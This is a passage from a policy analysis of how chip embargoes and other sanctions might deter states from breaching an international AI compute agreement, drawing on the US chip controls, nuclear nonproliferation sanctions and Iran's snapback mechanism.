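The simplest explanation is that Putin wanted control over Ukraine more than he feared any sanction the West was likely to impose. Russia kept fighting for years after it knew the consequences, which supports this. But he also seems to have expected to win within days or weeks, and a quick victory might have led the West to relax its sanctions sooner. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered. After the invasion, Biden denied having said that sanctions would deter Putin and added that "sanctions never deter". That contradicted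 months of statements by his own officials, and it goes too far. The invasion shows that a threat can fail even if the sender then acts quickly and goes beyond what it threatened, but one failure against a very determined target does not show that such threats always fail.

The parallel with AI is closest if a government thinks that an advanced model would secure its future and expects to have it soon.

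### Making the penalty automatic

A penalty that took effect without a new decision would remove some doubts about governments' resolve. The parties to an AI agreement could write into their own laws that chip sales to a country stop as soon as inspectors report a violation. Exporters and allies would have less opportunity to lobby for a delay, and the target could not hope that governments would back down in a crisis. But governments would lose the chance to catch an inspection error before sales stopped.

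Suppose inspectors detect 60 percent of violations and wrongly accuse a compliant state 10 percent of the time. If governments decide case by case, they might act on 70 percent of the correct reports and, after a second look, on 20 percent of the false ones. Violating then raises a state's chance of punishment from 2 to 42 percent, so a loss of 100 deters violations that would gain it less than 40. If the penalty is automatic, violating raises the chance from 10 to 60 percent, and the same loss deters gains below 50.

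The order reverses when false alarms are more common. If inspectors wrongly accused compliant states 30 percent of the time, the automatic penalty would deter violations that gain a state less than 30, while case-by-case decisions would deter those that gain it less than 36. An automatic penalty is therefore better suited to violations that are easy to establish, such as refusing entry to inspectors, than to suspicions about hidden chips.

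Automatic penalties also make it harder to bargain. A government might want to offer a violator partial relief in return for shutting down a data centre, but it couldn't if the law fixed the penalty. Officials who disliked the penalty might even avoid reporting the violation. And if any breach brought the full penalty, a state that had slightly exceeded a compute cap would face no further penalty for exceeding it tenfold. The sanctioning government would need to hold back part of the penalty for larger violations, and so give up some of the initial severity that Hufbauer and colleagues recommend.

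Sanctions required by law can also be less automatic than they look, because the legislature can change the law. The Glenn Amendment, an American law against nuclear proliferation, required sanctions against India and Pakistan. American exporters stood to lose farm sales and other contracts, and in 1999 Congress let the president waive many of the sanctions. A treaty with several members would be harder to amend, but each government would still have to make its own companies obey it.

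The parties could also make only the start of the penalty automatic. Chip deliveries would stop when inspectors reported a violation, and would resume after a fixed period unless the parties voted to extend the suspension. The accused state could use that time to show that the report was wrong. The time limit would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but a violator could hope that the parties would fail to agree and deliveries would soon resume. If deliveries instead stayed suspended until the parties voted to resume them, a deadlock would prolong the penalty for guilty and innocent states alike.

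## How the target's ability to adapt changes the effect

A sanction can start at once and in full, yet lose most of its force within a year or two as the target finds substitutes. Outsiders often misjudge how fast this happens. In 2022, some economists predicted that losing Russian gas would shrink Germany's economy by up to 12 percent. Russia then cut off the gas itself, and German output barely fell. Mohr and Trebesch (2025), in *Geoeconomics*, a review of research on economics and power politics, credit a rival group of economists who had expected buyers to find substitutes.

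Adaptability is how fast and cheaply a target can replace what a sanction takes away. A state considering whether to break a limit on AI will ask how long it would have to do without foreign chips and what it could use instead.

### The channels of adaptation

A state that expects to lose its chip supply can buy extra chips beforehand. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments might do this if they expected a worldwide ban on advanced AI, to keep computing power that inspectors don't monitor.

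The state can also turn to other suppliers. Few sellers outside the American-led coalition offer comparable chips, but a company can rent them in a foreign data centre without importing any. Tang and Tran (2026) consider this the easiest way around the American controls in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology. Some Chinese customers have reportedly used intermediaries to hide their identities.

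Smugglers can supply AI chips that nobody will sell openly. In a 2025 CNAS study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s in one place, they could exceed the loosest of the proposed caps, 10^27 operations, in about seven months, but they are divided among many buyers.

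Building a domestic chip industry takes much longer than replacing simpler inputs. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. But when Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies found new suppliers and expanded production at home, which weakened Japan's hold on the market.

Developers can also learn to do the same work with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 after about six years at the lower rate, or after less than two at the higher one. A chip embargo cannot stop this, because many of the methods spread through published research. The methods also help countries with plenty of chips, so a state under embargo may reach the capability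 that an agreement forbids and still be behind its rivals.

A target that loses one source of compute can often switch to another. Tang and Tran expect that if the United States restricted cloud rental, some Chinese firms would buy more hardware, perhaps from smugglers, and that if it licensed more hardware, they might rent less. Closing one source therefore hurts the target less than the number of chips it used to get that way would suggest.

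### How fast the loss fades

Suppose a sanction costs the target 10 units a month at first, and adaptation halves the monthly loss every 24 months. If the sanction stays in force indefinitely, the total loss is

10 × 24 / ln 2 ≈ 346

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. If the loss halves every 6 months instead, the total is only about 87.

| Time for the monthly loss to halve | Total loss | Loss in the first six months | Loss still to come after two years |
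| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 346 | 55 | 173 |
| 6 months | 87 | 43 | 5 |

If the chance of punishment is 0.8 after a violation and 0.1 otherwise, as earlier, the threat of this sanction would deter a slow adapter from any violation worth less than 242, but a fast adapter only from those worth less than 61.

Over the first six months, however, the two lose similar amounts. Adaptability therefore matters a great deal to a government that expects to endure the sanction for years, but little to one that cares only about the next few months, perhaps because it faces an election or a financial crisis.

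While a sanction is in force, the loss still to come shrinks. After two years the slow adapter has already suffered half of its total loss of 346, so the most the sender can offer in return for compliance is relief from the remaining 173. The fast adapter has only 5 left to lose. A sanction held in reserve would still threaten the full loss, 346 for the slow adapter and 87 for the fast one, provided the target had not prepared for it in the meantime.

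The target would probably still prepare, but more slowly, because imports are usually cheaper than substitutes while it can still buy them. If it adapts at half the speed, after two years the reserved threat shrinks from 346 to 245 for the slow adapter and from 87 to 22 for the fast one. Both remaining threats are larger than steady pressure would have left, but 22 is not much of a deterrent. A stockpile that covered the first year of a cut-off would weaken the threat by the same amounts, because the target could adapt at full speed while using it.

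The losses from a chip embargo may grow before they shrink. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites Epoch AI's estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a state still using its old chips after two years would be competing with states whose new chips were about twice as fast. Even if the embargo stayed the same, the state's monthly loss could grow for several years before its own industry began to close the gap. In that case, a sender that judged the embargo by its early results would underestimate its effect.

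### Why expected coercion leads states to prepare

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, explains why states reduce their dependence before anyone threatens them. In their model, a dominant country, the hegemon, controls inputs that other countries need. All governments first set industrial and trade policies. The hegemon then demands payments, trade restrictions or political concessions, and cuts off anyone who refuses. The others give in as long as losing access would hurt them more than complying.

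The hegemon can demand no more from the target than the target would lose without access. A country that has built a domestic alternative would lose less, so the hegemon can extract less from it. The alternative therefore benefits the country even if the hegemon never cuts off its access.

In the simplest version of the model, the input is a financial service, such as a payment system, that works better the more countries use it. Each country finds it best to abandon the hegemon's system completely and subsidise its own. All of them, including the hegemon, end up worse off than if coercion had been impossible and nobody had prepared for it, because they lose the benefits of a large shared system.

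This extreme result depends on strong assumptions. Only the hegemon can make threats, and the other countries are identical. The hegemon extracts as much as it can and always cuts off a country that refuses, so every country believes its threats. A penalty for breaking an AI limit would be narrower, since a state that respected the limit would owe nothing more. A government that trusted this would have less reason to build its own chips than countries do in the model. The model's hegemon also gains by committing to coerce less, because other countries then stay in its network and it keeps more of its power.

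Even a small alternative supplier can remove much of that power. According to the same paper, controlling 95 percent of an input is very different from controlling 85 percent. The IMF's *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) makes a similar point about alternative suppliers whose market share grows from 1 to 10 percent.

A standard formula from trade economics shows why. Suppose that a supplier whose price rises by 1 percent loses about 5 percent of its sales relative to its competitors. If a hegemon that supplies a share s of what a country buys then cuts it off, the cost of the input rises by a factor of

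(1 − s)^(−1/4)

The cost rises by 216 percent if the share is 99 percent, by 78 percent if it is 90 percent, and by only 19 percent if it is 50 percent. By this reasoning, a fairly small Chinese chip industry could greatly weaken an American threat long before that industry matched Nvidia. But the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet any demand at their old prices, and chipmakers need years to expand.

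Becko and O'Connor's *Strategic Resilience* models a small country whose larger trading partner may use tariffs to get better prices or political concessions. The small country can subsidise investment in advance. If the two governments disagree moderately about the concession, it subsidises equipment that would be useful if trade stopped. Towards the upper end of that range, it also accepts worse prices, and these expensive policies prevent the coercion. If the governments largely agree, or disagree very strongly, it uses subsidies only to get better prices. Presumably a country that largely agrees has little to resist, and one that disagrees very strongly would refuse the demand anyway.

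States that could accept the limit but would rather not are the ones an AI agreement most needs to deter, and they may therefore also have the most reason to prepare for sanctions. However, the model concerns a small country, whereas China is large enough to threaten its trading partners in return.

The country threatening sanctions can also prepare. *Strategic (Dis)Integration* (Becko and O'Connor, 2024) studies how a dominant country can set its policies in advance to gain power that it will use later. In the model of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, the hegemon might subsidise its exports so that foreign buyers come to rely on them. This is close to Howard Lutnick's argument for selling China the less advanced chips. *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (Benson, Smith and Dong, 2024) finds a risk in such dependence. It gives states leverage in political disputes, but that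 leverage can create incentives for war.

### The American chip controls

The American controls on AI chips are the best available example of how a large state adapts to losing access to such chips. They provide very little evidence about deterrence, because they deny the chips rather than threaten a penalty for breaking a limit.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences, normally refused, for chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 and for equipment to make advanced chips | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
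| October 2023 | New performance limits that also covered the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment | Chinese firms used memory that they had stockpiled |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with chip quotas for most countries | The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May, two days before companies had to comply |
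| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| July 2025 | A promise to license the H20 after all, followed in August by a demand for 15 percent of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | China approved imports selectively |

In the first two rounds, the seller, Nvidia, adapted fastest. The rules defined forbidden chips by their technical performance, so Nvidia could design new ones just below the limit, such as the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in 2024. The final training run took less than two months and about 3 × 10^24 operations. A company could therefore have used about three times as much compute as the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 operations, with chips that the United States had allowed Nvidia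 to sell.

The H200 decision loosened the controls considerably. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. Sellers must identify the users and prevent unauthorised remote access, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. Even with these conditions, some researchers estimate that Chinese companies could buy almost a million H200s.

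The H200 has more memory than the H100 but performs about the same number of operations per second. A million H200s would be about twelve times the number needed to perform more than 10^27 operations in a year. If China bought that many, an embargo would no longer keep it from breaking any of the proposed numerical caps.

The sales seem to have remained small. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing made some import approvals depend on purchases of domestic chips, under a 70:30 ratio, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless they had to. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026) that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no data-centre revenue from China. The company evidently did not expect the new licences to bring in much soon, though a forecast does not show actual sales.

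### What China has managed to replace

Estimates of China's own output vary, partly because Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, doesn't publish figures. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in presenting the controls as effective. According to the research that Tang and Tran cite, the H200 sales would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, which implies an output of fewer than 500,000.

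For the first two years, legal imports filled much of the gap. Nvidia's revenue from all products in China and Hong Kong rose from about $10 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2024 to $17 billion the next year. After the H20 decisions of 2025, the legal trade nearly stopped. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

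Lithography is one of two inputs that particularly hold back China's own chip production. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and exposes each layer of a chip several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Chinese firms bought many of the older machines while they could, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and around 40 percent in 2024. Part of this increase came from older orders that ASML could fill because other customers had delayed theirs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

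The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. That would supply about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips, which use eight stacks each. The firm expected CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 chips. The stockpile thus delayed the effect of the December 2024 US export rule by a year or more, much as a year's reserve does in the decay model.

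Despite these shortages, Chinese AI models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This gap does not measure the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers might have drawn level without them or might have lagged for other reasons. They can also learn from American models and published research, which narrows the gap without extra chips. A seven-month lag may matter a great deal in a race between rivals, but it would delay the violation of a fixed limit by only seven months.

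These figures suggest that a target can adapt more easily in developing AI models than in making chips. More than three years after the first controls, China still could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs, which fits a loss that takes years to halve. Its AI developers lost much less because they could use downgraded, smuggled and rented chips, as well as better algorithms. To estimate how much a cut-off would hurt, a government should consider all of these alternatives together, but nobody has reliable figures for most of them.

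### Which adaptation did the controls cause?

Critics say the controls created the industry they were meant to hold back. Before October 2022, Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly preferred Nvidia's chips and software, and Huawei struggled to win them over. The controls brought Huawei customers. In May 2024 the Chinese government also set up a third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. Export restrictions have had this effect elsewhere. Mohr and Trebesch cite a study which found that China's own limits on rare earth exports led to innovation and long-term productivity growth in foreign industries that used rare earths.

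Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided to make its own chips long before they were imposed. It launched its first national chip fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set ambitious targets for self-sufficiency. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. In July 2022, three months before the controls, analysts reported that SMIC was already making chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation it later used for Huawei's AI chips. On this view, the controls slowed an effort that would have gone ahead anyway. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Mohr and Trebesch also cite evidence that American export controls disrupted supplies to Chinese firms, although the affected American firms lost revenue and profits.

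The dates are inconclusive because American pressure also began before 2022. In 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, and nearly put it out of business before relenting. The next year it restricted sales to Huawei. Some of what China had planned by 2022 was a response to those two cases.

The American reversals don't settle whether the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. Tang and Tran see no sign that the H200 decision, which loosened the controls, has changed Beijing's course. That fits the view that China had always meant to replace American chips. But it also fits the theory of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in which a country prepares because it expects coercion in future. A government that has seen the H20 allowed, restricted and allowed again within two years has little reason to rely on the next licence.

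The Chinese state had probably already planned most of its chip investment, but most customers probably had not planned to switch to Chinese chips. Chinese internet companies had no commercial reason to adopt slower chips with less mature software, and few did so before they had to. Their orders matter because chipmakers improve with volume. If this is right, the United States gave up some future leverage in return for several years in which China had fewer chips. Whether that was a good exchange depends on the value of those years, which for an AI agreement depends on whether governments used them to negotiate one.

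The sender's conduct also affects the target's ability to adapt. Tang and Tran note that every added condition, such as monitoring the users of a chip, gives Beijing another reason to want its own computing power. An AI agreement that relied on the threat of a chip cut-off would need the same kind of monitoring, so it might lead the target to develop its own computing power sooner, which would weaken the threat.

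### Smaller states without a chip industry

Most countries could not respond as China has, because they have no advanced chip factories and could not build them soon enough to matter. They could stockpile, smuggle, rent or economise, but they would depend on whoever was willing to sell them new chips. In the decay model they resemble the slow adapter, and for some the loss might hardly fade at all.

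Senders tend to put pressure on weaker states. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) compares episodes of economic coercion with all 3,160 possible pairs among eighty economies. Very unequal relationships, those above 0.8 on its index, make up 31 percent of the pairs but account for 71 percent of the episodes. In 32 of the 36 cases where a state started the coercion, that state was the more powerful side. This is partly because the coercing states include the United States and China, each of which was more powerful than nearly every other economy on 2022 trade figures. Neither concentrated on the partners over which its advantage was greatest. The figures do not show whether the pressure worked.

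The AI Diffusion Rule illustrates what such a state could lose. It would have let the United States and 18 close allies have as many chips as they wanted, barred China, Russia and several others, and given most other countries a quota each. CSIS put this quota at a total of 49,901 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, through the end of 2027, which came to about 13,200 of the newer GB300 chips. Companies that met strict security requirements could have imported more.

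Even this quota would not have enforced a compute cap by itself. The rule set the frontier at 10^26 operations and aimed to keep these countries at least a generation behind it. At the rough rate used earlier, 49,901 H100s in one cluster could pass 10^26 operations in about two months. A chip quota limits how fast a state can train a model, so a government that is patient, or has few other uses for its chips, can still break a cap on training compute.

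Malaysia had the most to lose from a cut-off of chip supplies. CSIS cited projections that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with 628 megawatts leased to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A cut-off would leave much of this construction without the chips it was planned for. A country with no such plans would lose little, even if it depended entirely on foreign chips, because it would not have bought many anyway. The threat is therefore strongest against states that have invested heavily in AI but cannot make the hardware.

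CSIS did not expect countries in the middle group to accept their place. They might try to join the favoured allies, turn to China, or build a more modest AI industry that did not depend on Washington. Open models, which anyone can download and run, would make the last option easier. The rule encouraged open models by exempting them from its export controls on advanced models trained on American chips. A state that can download a capable model needs far fewer chips than one that has to train its own, so it loses less if it is cut off.

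A threat's effect on these states also depends on whether they have a second supplier. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two hegemons that sell to each other and compete for influence over other countries. Each is more likely to restrict sales to the other if their products are close substitutes, because a stronger rival would give third countries an alternative supplier. Countries that buy from both usually gain from this rivalry, since they can fall back on one hegemon if the other threatens to cut them off, and the two hegemons' demands partly cancel out. Allies that can use only one hegemon's products lack this protection.

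China currently has few advanced chips to spare for export, so it is a weak alternative for a country that wants to train large models. That could change within a few years. If China stayed outside an AI agreement, it could then supply a violator that the American-led coalition had cut off, and even a modest supply would remove much of the threat. If the United States and China both joined and enforced the agreement, a smaller state would have nowhere else to buy. But when the two hegemons in the model accommodate each other, the countries between them can end up worse off, so smaller states would have reason to ask for guaranteed access to chips before signing.

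## What nuclear and environmental agreements show about threatened penalties

In January 1961, American, British and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to catch a violator. That month, the strategist Fred Iklé argued in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", that catching a violator achieves little unless the violator fears what comes next. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that a state may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that hopes to do so.

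Iklé distinguished measures that only restore the earlier military balance from measures that leave the violator worse off, as he had already done in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). Suppose a state gains 100 by cheating if nobody responds, and the others have an 80 percent chance of detecting the cheating and responding. If they only restore the balance, the state gains 100 one time in five and otherwise ends up where it started, so its average gain is 20. Better detection would shrink this gain but could never turn it into a loss. To deter the state, the response must leave it worse off than before by more than 25, since 0.8 × 25 equals 0.2 × 100. With AI, even restoring the balance may be impossible, because the other parties could resume their own training and still not catch up with a violator that was months ahead.

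He expected economic and political sanctions to impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also doubted that governments would keep them up, because a long dispute would usually disrupt the injured state's other plans and because the public forgets. He thought that economic penalties needed to be backed by military measures, and that the parties had to show beforehand that they would pay for more weapons and risk an arms race.

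Iklé was thinking mainly of the Soviet Union, but forty years later Roberts stressed that most arms control had come to involve many countries, and that a breach rarely threatened them all. For example, Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Many governments friendly to the United States had also stopped trusting its accusations after it failed in the 1980s to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxin weapons. But Roberts notes that some governments also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violator.

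### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the accused state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Board does not need proof of a weapons programme. Under the standard inspection agreement, it can also report a state if the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material.

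The Security Council then makes its own decision and has no duty to punish anyone. A sanctions resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

| State | Board's report to the Security Council | First UN sanctions over its nuclear programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 1991 | Already under a general embargo since 1990 |
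| North Korea | 1993 and 2003 | October 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | None, because it had disclosed the programme itself |
| Iran | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | None |

A case can stall at the Board. Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but Britain, France and Germany wanted time to negotiate, and the Board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005. Sanctions therefore came more than four years after the discovery. In 2004, South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The amounts were tiny, though South Korea's alliance with the United States may also have helped.

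Enforcement can also stall at the UN Security Council. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions over its nuclear programme until the country tested a weapon. Russia and China opposed action against Syria, whose suspected reactor Israel had bombed in 2007.

A state that plans carefully can avoid many of the penalties for seeking nuclear weapons. In *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, Highsmith (2023), a former State Department lawyer, points out that a state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, after which the treaty no longer binds it. It can also enrich uranium to weapons grade under inspection without breaking the inspection rules, although other governments would almost certainly see this as a step towards a bomb. An ally of a permanent member of the UN Security Council may also escape the full penalty. An American president, for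 example, could veto UN sanctions on a US ally or insist on milder ones. An AI agreement with similar rules would let a state assemble the necessary chips lawfully and then withdraw before starting the forbidden training run.

### The states that never started

These delays make UN sanctions look like a weak deterrent, but American law has threatened its own penalties since the 1970s. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this threat has been one of the main reasons so few states have sought nuclear weapons. The success is hard to see because it consists of programmes that governments never started.

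The article combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In 1976, two years after India's first nuclear explosion, Congress began to require penalties for certain nuclear activities, so governments considering a weapons programme then had reason to expect them. If the threat worked, states that relied heavily on the United States should have become less likely to seek nuclear weapons after 1976, while states that relied on it little should have changed less.

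A made-up example shows why the comparison needs both groups. Suppose that 6 percent of the states in each group started a programme each decade before 1976, and that the rate then fell to 1 percent among dependent states and 5 percent among the rest. A general loss of interest in nuclear weapons could explain one percentage point of the drop in each group, and the threat might explain the other four points among the dependent states.

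In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) reports that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely accounts for the decline in nuclear programmes. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. These newer programmes belonged to fairly isolated governments with few ties to the United States to lose.

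Miller measures a country's dependence on the United States by their trade, the economic and military aid it receives, and the American troops stationed there. A civilian nuclear industry can add to this dependence. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, he argues that states with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek weapons, partly because they are more exposed to sanctions. A country that had built its economy around imported AI chips might likewise have the technical base to break a limit but a great deal to lose by doing so.

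Sanctions did much worse against programmes already under way. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller counts 22 such cases and only three successes. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book with his reply, discusses possible reasons for these late successes. The target may not have expected sanctions, as with South Korea and Taiwan, which had started their programmes before the American laws existed. Or the sanctions may have hurt more than the target expected, perhaps because many countries joined in. Miller explains Iraq's concessions, and Iran's temporary ones, in this way. These are the same mistakes that Hovi and colleagues thought necessary for an imposed sanction to succeed.

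In the mid-1970s, South Korea agreed to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials threatened to withhold finance for a nuclear power reactor and hinted that the whole relationship was at risk, including military protection. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan promised later that year to stop similar work, but in 1988 a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence that Taiwan was still pursuing a weapon. The United States then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

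Taiwan may have believed the American threats and persisted anyway. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, suggests that it may have feared losing American support even if it complied, or hoped to keep the work secret.

### Would they have stopped anyway?

The most serious alternative explanation is that the United States already protected its allies, so they did not want nuclear weapons. This is hard to rule out because Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops, which both protect allies and give Washington something to withdraw.

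The timing supports his case. South Korea and Taiwan had American protection when they began their programmes, so protection alone had not been enough to stop them. But that protection became less certain in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops from Asia and improving relations with China. South Korea began its programme in those years, while Taiwan had begun in the 1960s, after China's first nuclear test. Both may have given up partly to keep what remained of American protection. Bell et al. (2023) also credit American policy with helping to turn West Germany and Sweden away from nuclear weapons. Both had done so before Congress passed the sanctions laws of the 1970s, so the United States evidently had other ways to persuade them.

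If these states mainly feared losing protection, their cases are weaker evidence about the effect of trade penalties. The United States could threaten to leave South Korea exposed to an attack from the North. A coalition enforcing an AI agreement could make a comparable threat to its own allies, but not to China, which it does not protect.

Several other changes came at about the same time. The NPT took effect in 1970, and suppliers of nuclear equipment began coordinating their export rules in the mid-1970s. Miller's result holds when he accounts for whether each state had joined the NPT, but Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, points out that the treaty may have changed the behaviour even of states outside it. Testing this separately would be difficult because the periods after 1970 and after 1976 overlap almost completely. Macdonald mentions the suppliers' rules as another possible influence,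 though some accounts suggest they had little effect until the 1990s.

Andrew Coe thinks the book neglects the Soviet Union. He and Jane Vaynman have argued that the superpowers worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other states because each feared that if it let its allies have them, the other would do the same and both would lose influence. If this is right, the threat depended on cooperation between rivals, and smaller states could not easily escape American pressure by turning to Moscow. An AI agreement would need similar cooperation between the United States and China.

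The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat was as consistent as Miller suggests. President Jimmy Carter used waivers to keep sending nuclear fuel to India after a 1978 law restricted such exports. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it largely ignored Pakistan's nuclear programme and gave the country military aid. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary also finds a mixed record for American efforts in Iran, South Korea and Pakistan and over West German exports to Brazil, partly because the United States often put other goals first.

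These exceptions weaken the claim that every state faced a credible threat, but they fit the rest of the theory fairly well. Pakistan, for example, went ahead when it had become too useful to punish. A more basic limitation is that very few states have ever started a nuclear weapons programme. With around a dozen starts in two decades, different decisions by three or four governments could change the result considerably. There is good evidence that threats deterred some dependent states, particularly when taken together with the South Korean case, but we can't tell from it how many.

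### When the penalty was written into law

The 1994 version of the Glenn Amendment came close to an automatic penalty. Once the president determined that a state not recognised as a nuclear power had tested a nuclear weapon, the United States had to stop aid, arms sales, government credit and many exports to that state, and oppose loans to it from international institutions such as the World Bank. Highsmith notes that people called these sanctions a "death sentence" because they were so broad and the president could not waive them.

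India tested anyway on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. President Bill Clinton carried out the threat, imposing the sanctions on each country within days. But the threatened penalty was small compared with what India's new government hoped to gain. India received little American aid and had a large domestic economy. When its access to foreign loans tightened, it raised about $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad.

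Pakistan was much more vulnerable because it had few foreign reserves and relied on the International Monetary Fund. Clinton telephoned the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered aid if Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon. But Sharif faced intense public pressure to respond to India's tests, and an American law had already cut off most military and economic aid in 1990. The United States therefore had less left to threaten, and Pakistan had little reason to trust its promises.

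After the tests, the sanctions hurt Pakistan so badly that American officials began to fear a default. Within months, Congress passed the first of several laws easing the penalties, and President George W. Bush lifted most of what remained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's cooperation. In 2008 the United States persuaded the other nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their ban on selling to states that do not accept full inspections. But according to Highsmith, both countries' losses, including lost foreign investment, lasted well beyond the sanctions.

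The law may have delayed an Indian test, but it could not prevent one once a more determined government was in power. In December 1995, American officials confronted India with signs that it was preparing a test, and India did not go ahead. Its leaders had several reasons for caution, including the likely cost of sanctions. In 1998, Indian engineers hid their preparations from American satellites, so Washington had no chance to repeat the warning.

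The same penalties can also be severe for one state and trivial for another. Highsmith observes that most American allies receive no economic or military aid, so cutting it off would hardly affect them, but ending arms sales could damage their defences. An AI treaty whose only penalty was a chip cut-off would be similarly weak against a state that could make its own chips.

### Iran and the snapback clause

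Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67 percent cap on uranium enrichment, and the Security Council ended its sanctions on terms meant to prevent a veto from blocking their return.

Under the procedure, known as snapback, a party to the agreement could notify the Council that another party was failing badly to keep its promises. If the Council did not pass a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, six earlier sanctions resolutions took effect again. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but to stop the old ones from returning, they would have needed nine votes and the consent of every other permanent member.

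Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States nevertheless left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in April 2021 started enriching uranium to 60 percent, much closer to the 90 percent typical of weapons. The threat of snapback did not prevent this, probably in part because the American sanctions were already doing most of the damage, so snapback would have added relatively little.

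The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020. Most other Council members said it had lost the right to do so when it left the agreement, and ignored the attempt. That left Britain, France and Germany, whose right to invoke the clause would expire on 18 October 2025.

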